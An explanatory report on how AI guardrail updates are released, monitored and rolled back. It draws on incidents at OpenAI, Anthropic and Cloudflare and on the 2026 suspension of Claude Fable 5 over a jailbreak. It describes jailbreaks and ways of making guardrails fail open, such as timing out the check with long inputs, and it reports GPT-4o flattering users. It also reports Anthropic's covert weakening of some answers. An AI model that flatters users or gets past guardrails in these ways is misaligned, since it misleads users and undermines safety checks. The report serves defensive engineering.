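Cloudflare releases updates last to the customers who would lose most from a bad one. A provider releasing an emergency guardrail fix also has to consider where the attackers are. Starting with free accounts may serve both aims if attackers mostly use them, since they are easy to open. If attackers use paid developer accounts, starting with free users would delay the fix where it is most needed, and the provider should begin with the high-risk accounts.

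Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because a server that can't read a file fails immediately and visibly. But it is the company's own prediction, and its announcement includes no example of Snapstone stopping a bad configuration change. Cloudflare also says that configuration changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", so some can presumably still skip the stages. A guardrail provider also needs a fast route that skips the stages, and should reserve it for actions that staff have rehearsed, such as restoring the previous version.

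## Noticing a bad update and rolling it back

A provider can usually switch a guardrail on its own servers back to an earlier version within minutes, so the damage from a bad update depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed. Users complain when a guardrail becomes too strict, but almost never when it stops catching attacks. Rolling back reopens the hole that the update closed, and it can't restore an account or a task that the bad version ended.

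### The signals and how fast they arrive

The times below are rough estimates for a service that handles a million requests an hour.

| Signal | First useful reading | Best at revealing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and delays | Seconds to minutes | Crashes and overload | Wrong verdicts often look normal |
| Test attacks with known answers | Minutes | Lost detection | They cover only known attacks |
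| Flag rate by customer group | Minutes for large groups, hours for small ones | Excessive blocking | More blocks may simply mean more attacks |
| Retries and abandoned sessions | Minutes to hours | Blocks that interrupt real work | Attackers also retry |
| Human review of samples | About an hour | Whether the blocked requests were harmless | Samples are small |
| Support complaints | Hours to days | Faults that nobody thought to measure | They resemble everyday complaints |
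| Appeals | Days to weeks | Wrongly suspended accounts | Many people never appeal |

Error counts mean different things on different platforms. A blocked request to Claude returns a successful response, but Azure OpenAI returns error code 400 for a blocked prompt, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A filter that has become too strict therefore raises the error count on Azure. LangWatch, which makes monitoring tools for AI applications, returns code 403 both when its guardrail blocks a request and when the check itself crashes. Engineers who count only the codes can't distinguish a crash from a wave of attacks, so they also need to count the accompanying messages.

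Retries are most informative when they come from accounts with a long, ordinary history. If 40 established customers who rarely see a refusal all start rewording their questions within ten minutes of an update, the update is the likely cause. Someone then has to read the blocked requests. If most of the new blocks are mistakes, reading 30 is enough to find out. But even if all 30 were blocked correctly, the error rate could still be as high as about 10% under the 3/n bound.

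### When the guardrail stops catching attacks

When an update makes a guardrail miss attacks, people who get a harmful answer they wanted don't report it, and the flag rate hardly changes. Suppose attacks make up 0.01% of requests and the guardrail flags 0.5% of all traffic, mostly by mistake or as a safety margin. If an update makes it miss every attack and changes nothing else, the flag rate falls to 0.49%. Detecting that fall takes about 7.7 million requests in each group, by the formula for sizing a canary. Collecting them would take more than 15 hours even with half of all traffic on each version, and an engineer who noticed the fall might well mistake it for an improvement.

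A guardrail that fails open is just as hard to notice. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered with code 200, which means success. The response contains an error message about the filter, but the customer's software has to check for it. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported a partial failure, in which its AI guardrail's detection of unsafe topics failed intermittently.

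The best way to detect such a loss is to test the live guardrail every few minutes with attacks it should block, and raise an alarm if one gets through. Each test needs many attacks because the fault may affect only some servers. If a tenth of the servers are failing, one attack sent to a random server finds the fault only 10% of the time, while 50 attacks find it 99.5% of the time.

The tests have to follow the same route as customers' requests and reach every region and type of server. Some guardrails reuse stored scores for prompts they have already checked, so a repeated test attack could get the right verdict even if the classifier had stopped working. Changing a few irrelevant words each time avoids this. The test accounts must also be exempt from automatic bans.

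The test set should include harmless prompts and some attacks that engineers have kept out of training. Without those attacks, a classifier could keep blocking the familiar test prompts while missing close variants. These tests can't reveal that the guardrail can no longer stop an attack nobody has recorded, so they supplement human review of the traffic it let through.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

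Two well-documented AI failures in 2025 show how a bad update can pass its tests. The first came from a change to the model and the second involved the systems that run it, so neither was a guardrail update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the release, the update did well in a broad set of automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

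One of those numbers, the trial's count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to the update's training. A model that had learned to please people would get good ratings in the trial too. A guardrail that had stopped blocking anything could also do well in such a trial, since users rarely object to getting the answer they asked for.

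OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company was convinced the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

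Guardrail providers can likewise apply a quick partial remedy first and a complete one after it. The 24 hours are also a warning that a rollback takes minutes only if the old version is still running, or can start quickly, and has enough servers for all the traffic.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic took much longer to recognise its problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three overlapping faults:

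- From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and at the peak two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
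- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs to run on a particular chip. The model sometimes lost the most likely next word from its list of options.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating late in the month. It made its first repair on 28 August and others in September. On 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared, Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

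Anthropic had used canaries, benchmarks and spot checks. The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and partly because the benchmark results varied too much by chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

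Average rates also understated how much some users were affected, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, their later messages were likely to go there too. A guardrail provider should therefore track how many accounts have had several requests blocked, as well as the share of all requests that are blocked.

The degradation of Opus 4.1 ended on 28 August after 56.5 hours, when Anthropic reversed a software rollout, according to a status notice quoted by Willison (2025). But Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted text until 2 September. Reversing a change for one model is a good time to check every other model that received it. The compiler fault surfaced because engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. An old guardrail rule might similarly be masking another fault, which is another reason to leave the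 rule in recording mode before deleting it.

Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but three more changes made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again says that complaints at first looked like normal variation. One change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning at every later step. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the error.

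That fault lasted 15 days. Another change, a lower default for how long the model reasons, lasted 34 days before users' objections persuaded Anthropic to reverse it. The third, an instruction to keep answers short, lasted four days. Anthropic withdrew it as soon as a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. An investigation was already under way, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that a sensitive test on the right subject is much faster than waiting for complaints to form a pattern.

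### Choosing a form of rollback

In 2024, many of CrowdStrike's customers could not receive the repair because their machines could not restart. A hosted guardrail avoids that problem, but rolling back an update immediately exposes the model to everyone who knows the jailbreak it blocked. The risk may also have grown since the release, because news of the fix can draw attention to the attack and someone may have published the technique. The provider should search recent traffic for new attempts before deciding whether to roll back.

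A full rollback is only one option. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests an hour, and a new classifier wrongly blocks 5,000 of them, all from one group of business customers. The service also receives 100 jailbreak attempts an hour, two of them from that group's accounts. The new classifier stops 95% of these attempts, and the old one stops none.

| Option | Harmless requests blocked per hour | Jailbreak attempts that reach the model per hour |
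|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | 5,000 | 5 |
| Full rollback | 0 | 100 |
| Rollback for the affected group | 0 | 7 |
| Looser threshold | 1,000 | 30 |
| Fallback to a weaker model | 0, but 5,000 get weaker answers | 5 |

Compared with keeping the new version, a full rollback avoids wrongly blocking 5,000 harmless requests but lets through 95 more attacks. It does less harm only if a successful attack is less than about 53 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request. Rolling back only for the affected group lets through about two more attacks, so it does less harm than keeping the new version even if a successful attack is 2,000 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request.

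The group rollback works only if the provider knows who is affected. It also leaves an unprotected route that attackers may look for. This risk is smaller with verified business accounts than with free ones. If the new version is crashing, or mistaken blocks affect all kinds of customers, a full rollback is usually better.

A looser threshold helps only if the wrongly blocked requests score just above the current threshold, which the provider can check from stored scores. The weaker model needs enough capacity for the additional requests. Because it also receives the 95 blocked attempts, it must be too weak to help much with them.

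With any of these options, the provider can keep a narrow text signature that it released before the new classifier.

An automatic process can undo a rollback. In one outage described by OpenAI, engineers restored service by reversing a bad configuration. But a bug kept the system from blocking that configuration, and an automatic deployment applied it again, causing ChatGPT and other services to fail a second time. After a rollback, staff should confirm that no automatic process can bring the bad version back.

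Recovery can also overload a service. When Cloudflare restored its feature file in November 2025, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard, and Cloudflare reports that the dashboard's availability was reduced for another 50 minutes. After a guardrail rollback, people and programs may resend thousands of blocked requests at once. After a different outage, OpenAI decided to make rollbacks gradual by default and keep faster methods for emergencies. If a guardrail is blocking harmless work but not crashing, spreading the rollback over a few minutes does little harm and gives staff time to see whether the old version still works.

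### When to fail open and when to fail closed

Sometimes the guardrail gives no verdict. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, warns that companies often give a guardrail much less capacity than the model it protects. When traffic surges, the guardrail is overloaded first. Requests to it time out, and the system then handles them in a way nobody chose.

By default, Microsoft's filter fails open and LangWatch's fails closed. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that also fails closed by default. Customers can choose to have it fail open, but that never overrides a decision to block. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and models, advises customers to start by only recording verdicts, then block violations but ignore guardrail errors, and finally block on errors too if they need strict compliance.

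Cisco's *Fail modes* separates two kinds of failure in DefenseClaw, a guardrail for software agents. The guardrail may be unreachable, or it may return a nonsensical answer. By default, DefenseClaw lets the agent continue in both cases, because Cisco considers a brief gap in inspection better than disabling a programmer's tool every time the guardrail restarts. For a strict service with a single customer, Cisco recommends blocking only on nonsensical answers, which probably indicate a misconfiguration. For regulated services that several customers share, it recommends blocking in both cases.

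A simple comparison explains why the right choice varies. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks the guardrail would have stopped, H the harm from one successful attack, and R the harm from refusing one harmless request. When a is small, failing open does less harm if:

a × H < R

If one request in 10,000 is such an attack, failing open is better as long as a successful attack is less than 10,000 times as bad as a refusal. That is plausible for insults but very unlikely for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon.

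The comparison assumes that attackers don't know about the failure. If they can cause it, for instance by sending a document so long that the check times out, most of the unchecked requests may be attacks. When the check times out on a single request, the service should retry the check and block the request if the retry fails, even if the service would fail open during a general outage.

Before choosing to fail open or closed, the provider should try to keep some protection running. The first step is to go back to the last working configuration, as Cloudflare does. If no working classifier is available, the provider could apply its text signatures alone or send requests to a weaker model. It can fail open for a limited time on a service that can do little damage, such as one that sorts email, but should fail closed where one answer could be catastrophic. It has to decide this for each service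 in advance, because a broken classifier can't sort requests by topic. If the provider's data rules allow it, the guardrail should also check the stored traffic once it is working again.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Sophos's faulty signature removed the programs that would have repaired it, and Microsoft Defender deleted shortcuts that no later update could fully restore. The actions that follow a guardrail's verdict can do similar damage.

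Account bans are the most common of these. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but this isn't the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users didn't appeal (there were about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans). If a bad update wrongly banned 1,000 people and they appealed at that rate, they would add 35 appeals to the usual 2,200 or so a day. Wrongly banned people probably appeal more often than others, but the provider would still need to count appeals by guardrail version to notice the increase.

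OpenAI had to reverse a batch of mistaken suspensions on 5 June 2026. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status messages, indicates that services recovered within three hours. Five hours after that, OpenAI was still finding affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes another difficulty after a mass ban. The user says that their early appeal was automatically rejected and that support staff then couldn't restore the account, although people who hadn't appealed got theirs back. This is one person's report, but a provider can easily avoid the risk by recording which guardrail version caused each ban. It can then reverse all of that version's bans together, whatever happened to the appeals.

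A ban can do lasting harm even if the provider lifts it. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then reinstated 11 days later with an apology. It also notes that banned users lose access to saved prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients. Anthropic reduces this harm by letting people with banned personal accounts log in to export their data.

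Reports to authorities are harder to take back. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same six months to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. Most came from matching files against known material, which works much like an antivirus signature. But 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and a faulty update to such a classifier could lead the provider to report innocent people. The provider can send a correction, but an investigator may already have seen the person's name.

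Some of the damage is easier to prevent than to repair. While a new version is on trial, it should block requests and leave the following actions to safer processes:

- **Bans:** put them in a queue for a few days, and carry one out earlier only if the old version agrees or a person has reviewed the case.
- **Reports:** continue those based on known material or the old classifier, and have a trained person promptly check anything that only the new classifier flags. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, so they can't simply wait for the trial to end.
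- **Agent tasks:** pause the task and save its progress instead of ending it, so that the agent can continue after a mistaken block.
- **Deletions:** hide the content and keep a copy that the provider can restore, unless the law forbids keeping it.

The delay lets some abusive accounts stay open longer, but the guardrail still applies to their harmful requests, so the added harm is usually small. An account that is causing serious harm should go straight to a person who can ban it.

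### A rollback worked through in advance

OpenAI's staff had to decide how much weight to give a vague doubt when the launch was already close. Writing triggers before a release makes such decisions easier, and one person needs the authority and the computer access to act on them. Before its recent changes, Cloudflare gave only a few people emergency access, and their tools were limited.

In this invented example, a provider is releasing a retrained classifier against the "Professor Marlow" jailbreak, in which a fictional chemist ignores all rules. Ruth Adeyemi is in charge of the release, and a deputy can act if she doesn't answer within two minutes.

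| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The guardrail fails on more than 0.1% of requests for one minute | Automatic full rollback |
| A stored attack that the old version blocks gets through twice in a row | The release pauses, and Adeyemi decides within five minutes |
| A customer group has three times its usual flag rate and at least 20 additional blocks | Two reviewers read up to 30 of the blocked requests |
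| More than half of those requests are harmless | Adeyemi chooses a form of rollback within ten minutes |

The service receives a million requests an hour, of which 10,000 come from games studios. The guardrail normally flags 0.5% of the studios' requests.

- **14:00:** The canary starts with 1% of traffic. The test attacks give the expected results.
- **14:20:** After two larger rings, the new version reaches everyone. The studios' requests in the canary were too few to reveal a problem.
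- **14:35:** The guardrail has blocked 38 requests from studios since the full release, when about 12 would be normal. This sets off the third trigger.
- **14:42:** The reviewers have read 30 of the 38 requests. They judge 21 to be harmless dialogue for fictional scientists.
- **14:45:** Adeyemi sees 40 jailbreak attempts in the past hour, none from a studio. She restores the old classifier for the studios only and keeps the text signature for everyone.
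- **14:47:** The switch is complete. Staff resend the 21 harmless requests, which now pass, and a copied Marlow prompt, which the signature still blocks.
- **14:50:** Staff lock the studios' setting so that no automatic deployment can reverse it. They then look for interrupted agent tasks and cancel any bans in the queue that came from the faulty verdicts.

The fault wrongly blocks about 50 requests in total. If the provider had watched only the overall flag rate, it would have seen a rise from 0.50% to 0.51%, and the studios would probably have had to report the problem.

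## Telling customers and letting them control updates

When a provider changes a guardrail's classifier, products that other companies have built on it can suddenly lose working features. Those companies would like to hear about the change in advance, test it on their own requests and postpone it if it causes problems. Providers respond that customers who delay an update stay exposed to the attack it is meant to stop, and that a detailed announcement helps attackers get around the fix. How much control customers should have depends mostly on whom the guardrail protects.

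### Who should decide when an update applies

Some guardrails protect the customer. A company whose AI assistant reads incoming email needs protection from prompt injection, in which text hidden in a message gives the model instructions. If the company delays a filter update for a week, it mainly risks its own data, so it can reasonably weigh that risk against the chance that the update breaks the assistant.

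Other guardrails protect the public from the people using the model. If customers could choose any version of a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, an attacker could open an account and pick a version without the fix. The provider should decide when these updates apply, and restore an old version only where it has judged the risk acceptable, such as for a group of verified business accounts.

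Even when customers bear the risk themselves, long delays do far more damage than short ones. Suppose a guardrail has 1,000 customers, and 600 install a fix at once, 300 test it for a week first, and 100 stay on the old version for 90 days. The group that tests has 2,100 customer-days of exposure, while the group that stays on the old version has 9,000, or 81% of the total. A provider can let customers delay a fix for a week with fairly little added exposure if the delay ends automatically.

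### What customers could control in 2026

Google's Model Armor, which screens requests and answers for other companies' AI applications, has the most detailed controls. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains that customers can choose a numbered version or follow one of two labels that move to newer versions, "Latest" or "Stable" (the default). When a new version becomes Stable, the previous one keeps working for 90 days, then Google switches any remaining customers to the new one. Each response includes the number of the version that produced the verdict.

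Google normally makes a version Stable after testing, steady daily use and few customer complaints, but it can do so sooner to counter a critical threat. An urgent fix could therefore reach customers on Stable early. Customers on an older numbered version would stay exposed until they switched or Google retired that version.

Delaying an update can leave customers with more false positives. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, version 3 came out on 25 May 2026 with better detection and significantly fewer false positives. It became Stable in most regions on 18 September, so customers there on the default setting spent 116 days with a filter that was worse in both respects. Google had announced the switch for 31 August and didn't post a later date in the release notes until 2 September.

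Filters can also change after a customer chooses a numbered version, although Google promises these customers "fixed, unchanged behavior." Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists an upgrade to the filters for hate speech and dangerous content under version 3 on 20 July, eight weeks after that version came out, and changes to jailbreak detection under version 4 in November, two months after its release. Both versions were still "Latest" when Google changed them, so the promise may hold only once a version is "Stable."

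AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a version as a snapshot of the customer's own guardrail, and customers can switch between snapshots. It doesn't promise that Amazon's classifiers behind the guardrail's settings will stay the same. Customers can also choose between an established "Classic" tier of filters and a more capable "Standard" one. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents this choice as control over when to adopt new capabilities, and recommends moving less critical work first.

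Amazon and Microsoft both let customers see a guardrail's verdicts without enforcing them. Amazon calls this detect mode, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for finding false positives before a guardrail goes live. On Foundry, its AI platform, Microsoft lets customers label harmful content without blocking it and choose a guardrail for each request. A customer could therefore try new settings on 1% of its traffic, but Microsoft's instructions don't describe a way to keep an older classifier.

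CrowdStrike has let customers hold back detection content for its main product since the 2024 crash, but its AI detection product offers less control. In March 2026 the company began using several models together to detect malicious prompts. In a short release note, Lapine told customers that the improvement applied automatically, but gave no figures for accuracy or false positives. CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules* explains how customers can set the product to report detections instead of blocking them, or supply examples of harmless prompts, but it lists no setting for choosing the detector's version.

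A customer who discovers a bad update can switch the guardrail from blocking to report-only mode, but then it no longer blocks attacks. Keeping the old version blocking while the new one runs in shadow mode is safer. With Google's service, a customer could do this by sending copies of its requests through a second configuration set to "Latest".

Software between the customer and the guardrail can also change the result. Kong makes a gateway that connects applications to AI models. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* lists an April 2026 change that makes the gateway block by default on new Model Armor filters it doesn't recognise. This closes a gap in protection, but customers may see new refusals without changing any settings.

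### Finding out why a verdict changed

A classifier's mistakes are harder to trace than a signature's. Bassill, who promotes a security AI that runs on customers' own hardware, argued in late 2024 that engineers can debug a signature's false positives in minutes but may need hours or days to debug a language model's changed verdicts. Even then, the vendor often can't fully explain what changed. Bassill added that customers of hosted models usually couldn't go back to the previous day's model.

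Bassill gives no measurements and has a product to sell, but the basic argument is sound, since retraining can change verdicts on unrelated requests. Still, a customer whose requests suddenly fail mainly needs to know whether the update caused the failures. If the old version is available, the customer can send 50 blocked requests through both versions. If the old version accepts 45 and the new one accepts none, the update is almost certainly the cause. Bassill's product can replay several hours of recent traffic through earlier models to make this comparison.

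An old version is therefore useful for diagnosis even to customers who would never rely on it for protection. If giving customers access to the old version would be dangerous, the provider can run the comparison for them and report only the number of changed verdicts.

### What to put in a notice

Many release notes are too vague to help customers. In March 2026 Google told customers that it had improved jailbreak detection to reduce false positives and false negatives, but it did not say which requests might get different verdicts. A note from September 2025 was better because it named the kinds of attack that a new model caught more often, such as attempts to manipulate the system's instructions. Attackers already knew about these kinds of attack, so naming them revealed little.

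More specific details can help attackers. In April 2026 Google stopped naming the matching signature when Model Armor found malware in a file, partly "to enhance security". Someone altering a malicious file until it passes could use the name to work out which part to change. But the verdict alone also helps them, so removing the name probably slows them only a little.

A provider can usually describe the effect of an emergency fix without revealing what it matches. For the invented "Professor Marlow" jailbreak, a notice might read:

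> At 14:20 UTC we updated our chemistry classifier to version 12. It may block more fiction about scientists. If it blocks your legitimate work, please send us the request ID. We will review this change within a week.

A notice about the update would tell a games studio at once why its dialogue had failed. Attackers would learn little from it, since they can already see that their prompt has stopped working. The provider should send the notice once the fix has reached everyone, because an earlier one would encourage attackers to use the jailbreak while they still could. If the release takes 20 minutes, customers lose almost nothing by waiting.

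### Guardrails that customers install themselves

Some guardrails run on the customer's computers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard 2, which anyone can download. Customers choose which version to run, but an urgent fix protects only those who install it, and the developer can't roll back a bad update for them.

The way a customer installs the guardrail affects how quickly a fix arrives. Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) lists a release of the company's guardrail as a container (a ready-to-run software package) with both a version number and the tag "stable". A customer who installs by version number keeps that version until someone changes the setting, while one who installs by the "stable" tag may get a new version at the next restart without noticing.

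Attackers can download a public guardrail too. They can test thousands of prompts on their own machines, where no provider can see the attempts or ban their accounts. When a new version comes out, they can run the same prompts through both versions, find the attacks that only the new one blocks, and use them on customers who haven't updated. Publishing a fix may therefore increase the danger to customers who are slow to update, as can happen with ordinary security patches.

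Developers could reduce the delay by separating urgent content from the model, as antivirus vendors do. With gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, a customer's software could fetch an edited policy automatically without replacing the model. The software should test each new policy on a few known requests and keep a copy of the last one that worked.

### Anthropic's invisible safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and users weren't told when some of its safeguards were applied. They covered requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation from the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety. Anthropic would make the model less effective on these requests by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activations or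 adding a small set of specially trained parameters. By contrast, users could see when a blocked request about cybersecurity or biology went to a weaker model.

Anthropic already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and said the safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break this rule. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would get deliberately weakened answers. The true share is probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users.

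Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several distinct complaints:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
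- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, warned that the limits would hold back AI research on diseases such as cancer.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared for academic research.

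Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

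An attacker who can see each block can reword a request until it passes, so the provider has to block a wider range of similar requests, including more harmless ones. But hiding the safeguard makes its mistakes harder to notice. A researcher who gets a weakened answer may blame the model or spend days building on bad code, and can't appeal against a block they don't know about. The provider loses most of the complaints and retries that would reveal a faulty update, and outsiders can't check its claim that false positives are rare.

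Anthropic's visible biology safeguards also blocked too much at launch, but users could see the problem, and Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. A provider can reasonably keep the details of a safeguard secret, but it should tell users when the safeguard has changed an answer they received.

Critics of the restriction still opposed it after Anthropic made the safeguards visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals.

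### What the law requires providers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of very large AI models to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define four categories of these incidents in almost identical terms. A failed guardrail update fits best under harm from a "catastrophic risk". The other three categories cover stolen or altered model parameters, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer.

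That term means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaped control. The assessments below are readings of the two texts, not court rulings.

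| Result of a faulty guardrail update | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocks a hospital's harmless requests | Almost certainly not | Wrong refusals don't fit any category |
| Attacks get through for six hours, with no known harm | Almost certainly not | This category requires harm |
| The model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Very probably | The harm and the model's role both fit |
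| The same help leads to three injuries | Unclear | The actual harm may or may not have to reach the threshold |
| A criminal uses the model to write malware that does $2 billion of damage | Unclear | The criminal's involvement may count as human oversight |

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Regulators will therefore hear little about near misses.

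California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, not of a faulty update, so a developer could find a broken guardrail weeks before it had an incident to report.

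Other duties may apply even if nobody is hurt. Developers must publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but neither law specifies whether adding a new guardrail counts. Adding a separate classifier probably doesn't, while adding a safeguard that puts trained parameters into the model is more likely to. The largest developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer has promised a particular safeguard in its framework, a rollback that removes it could be a violation. In New York, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

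Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they usually won't apply to companies that only make guardrails. Customers won't learn much from the incident reports either, because both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. A customer that wants prompt notice of guardrail changes, version numbers in every response or a right to delay updates needs to put these in its contract.

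## Claude Fable 5: an emergency guardrail update in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a guardrail under a government order. Three days after Claude Fable 5 became public, US officials responded to a reported jailbreak by restricting who could use the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained safety classifier that stopped the reported technique almost every time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Much of the case is public, but not how Anthropic released the new classifier.

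### The launch and the report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. The underlying model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers therefore sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users were notified. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests as well, and reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

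Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks, and it kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate them.

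Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

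On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order, issued under export-control powers, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users, who lost access by about 10 p.m.

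The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan (2026) reports both accounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic did know about Amazon's finding, but it may not have known why officials considered it so dangerous.

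### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's account of 30 June added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. On the severity scale Anthropic published in July, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating.

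Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending computer systems. According to The Decoder, she considered the government's response wildly disproportionate.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. That point answers part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what weaker models could produce, but an attacker could try the same technique on harder targets, where only a model like Mythos would succeed.

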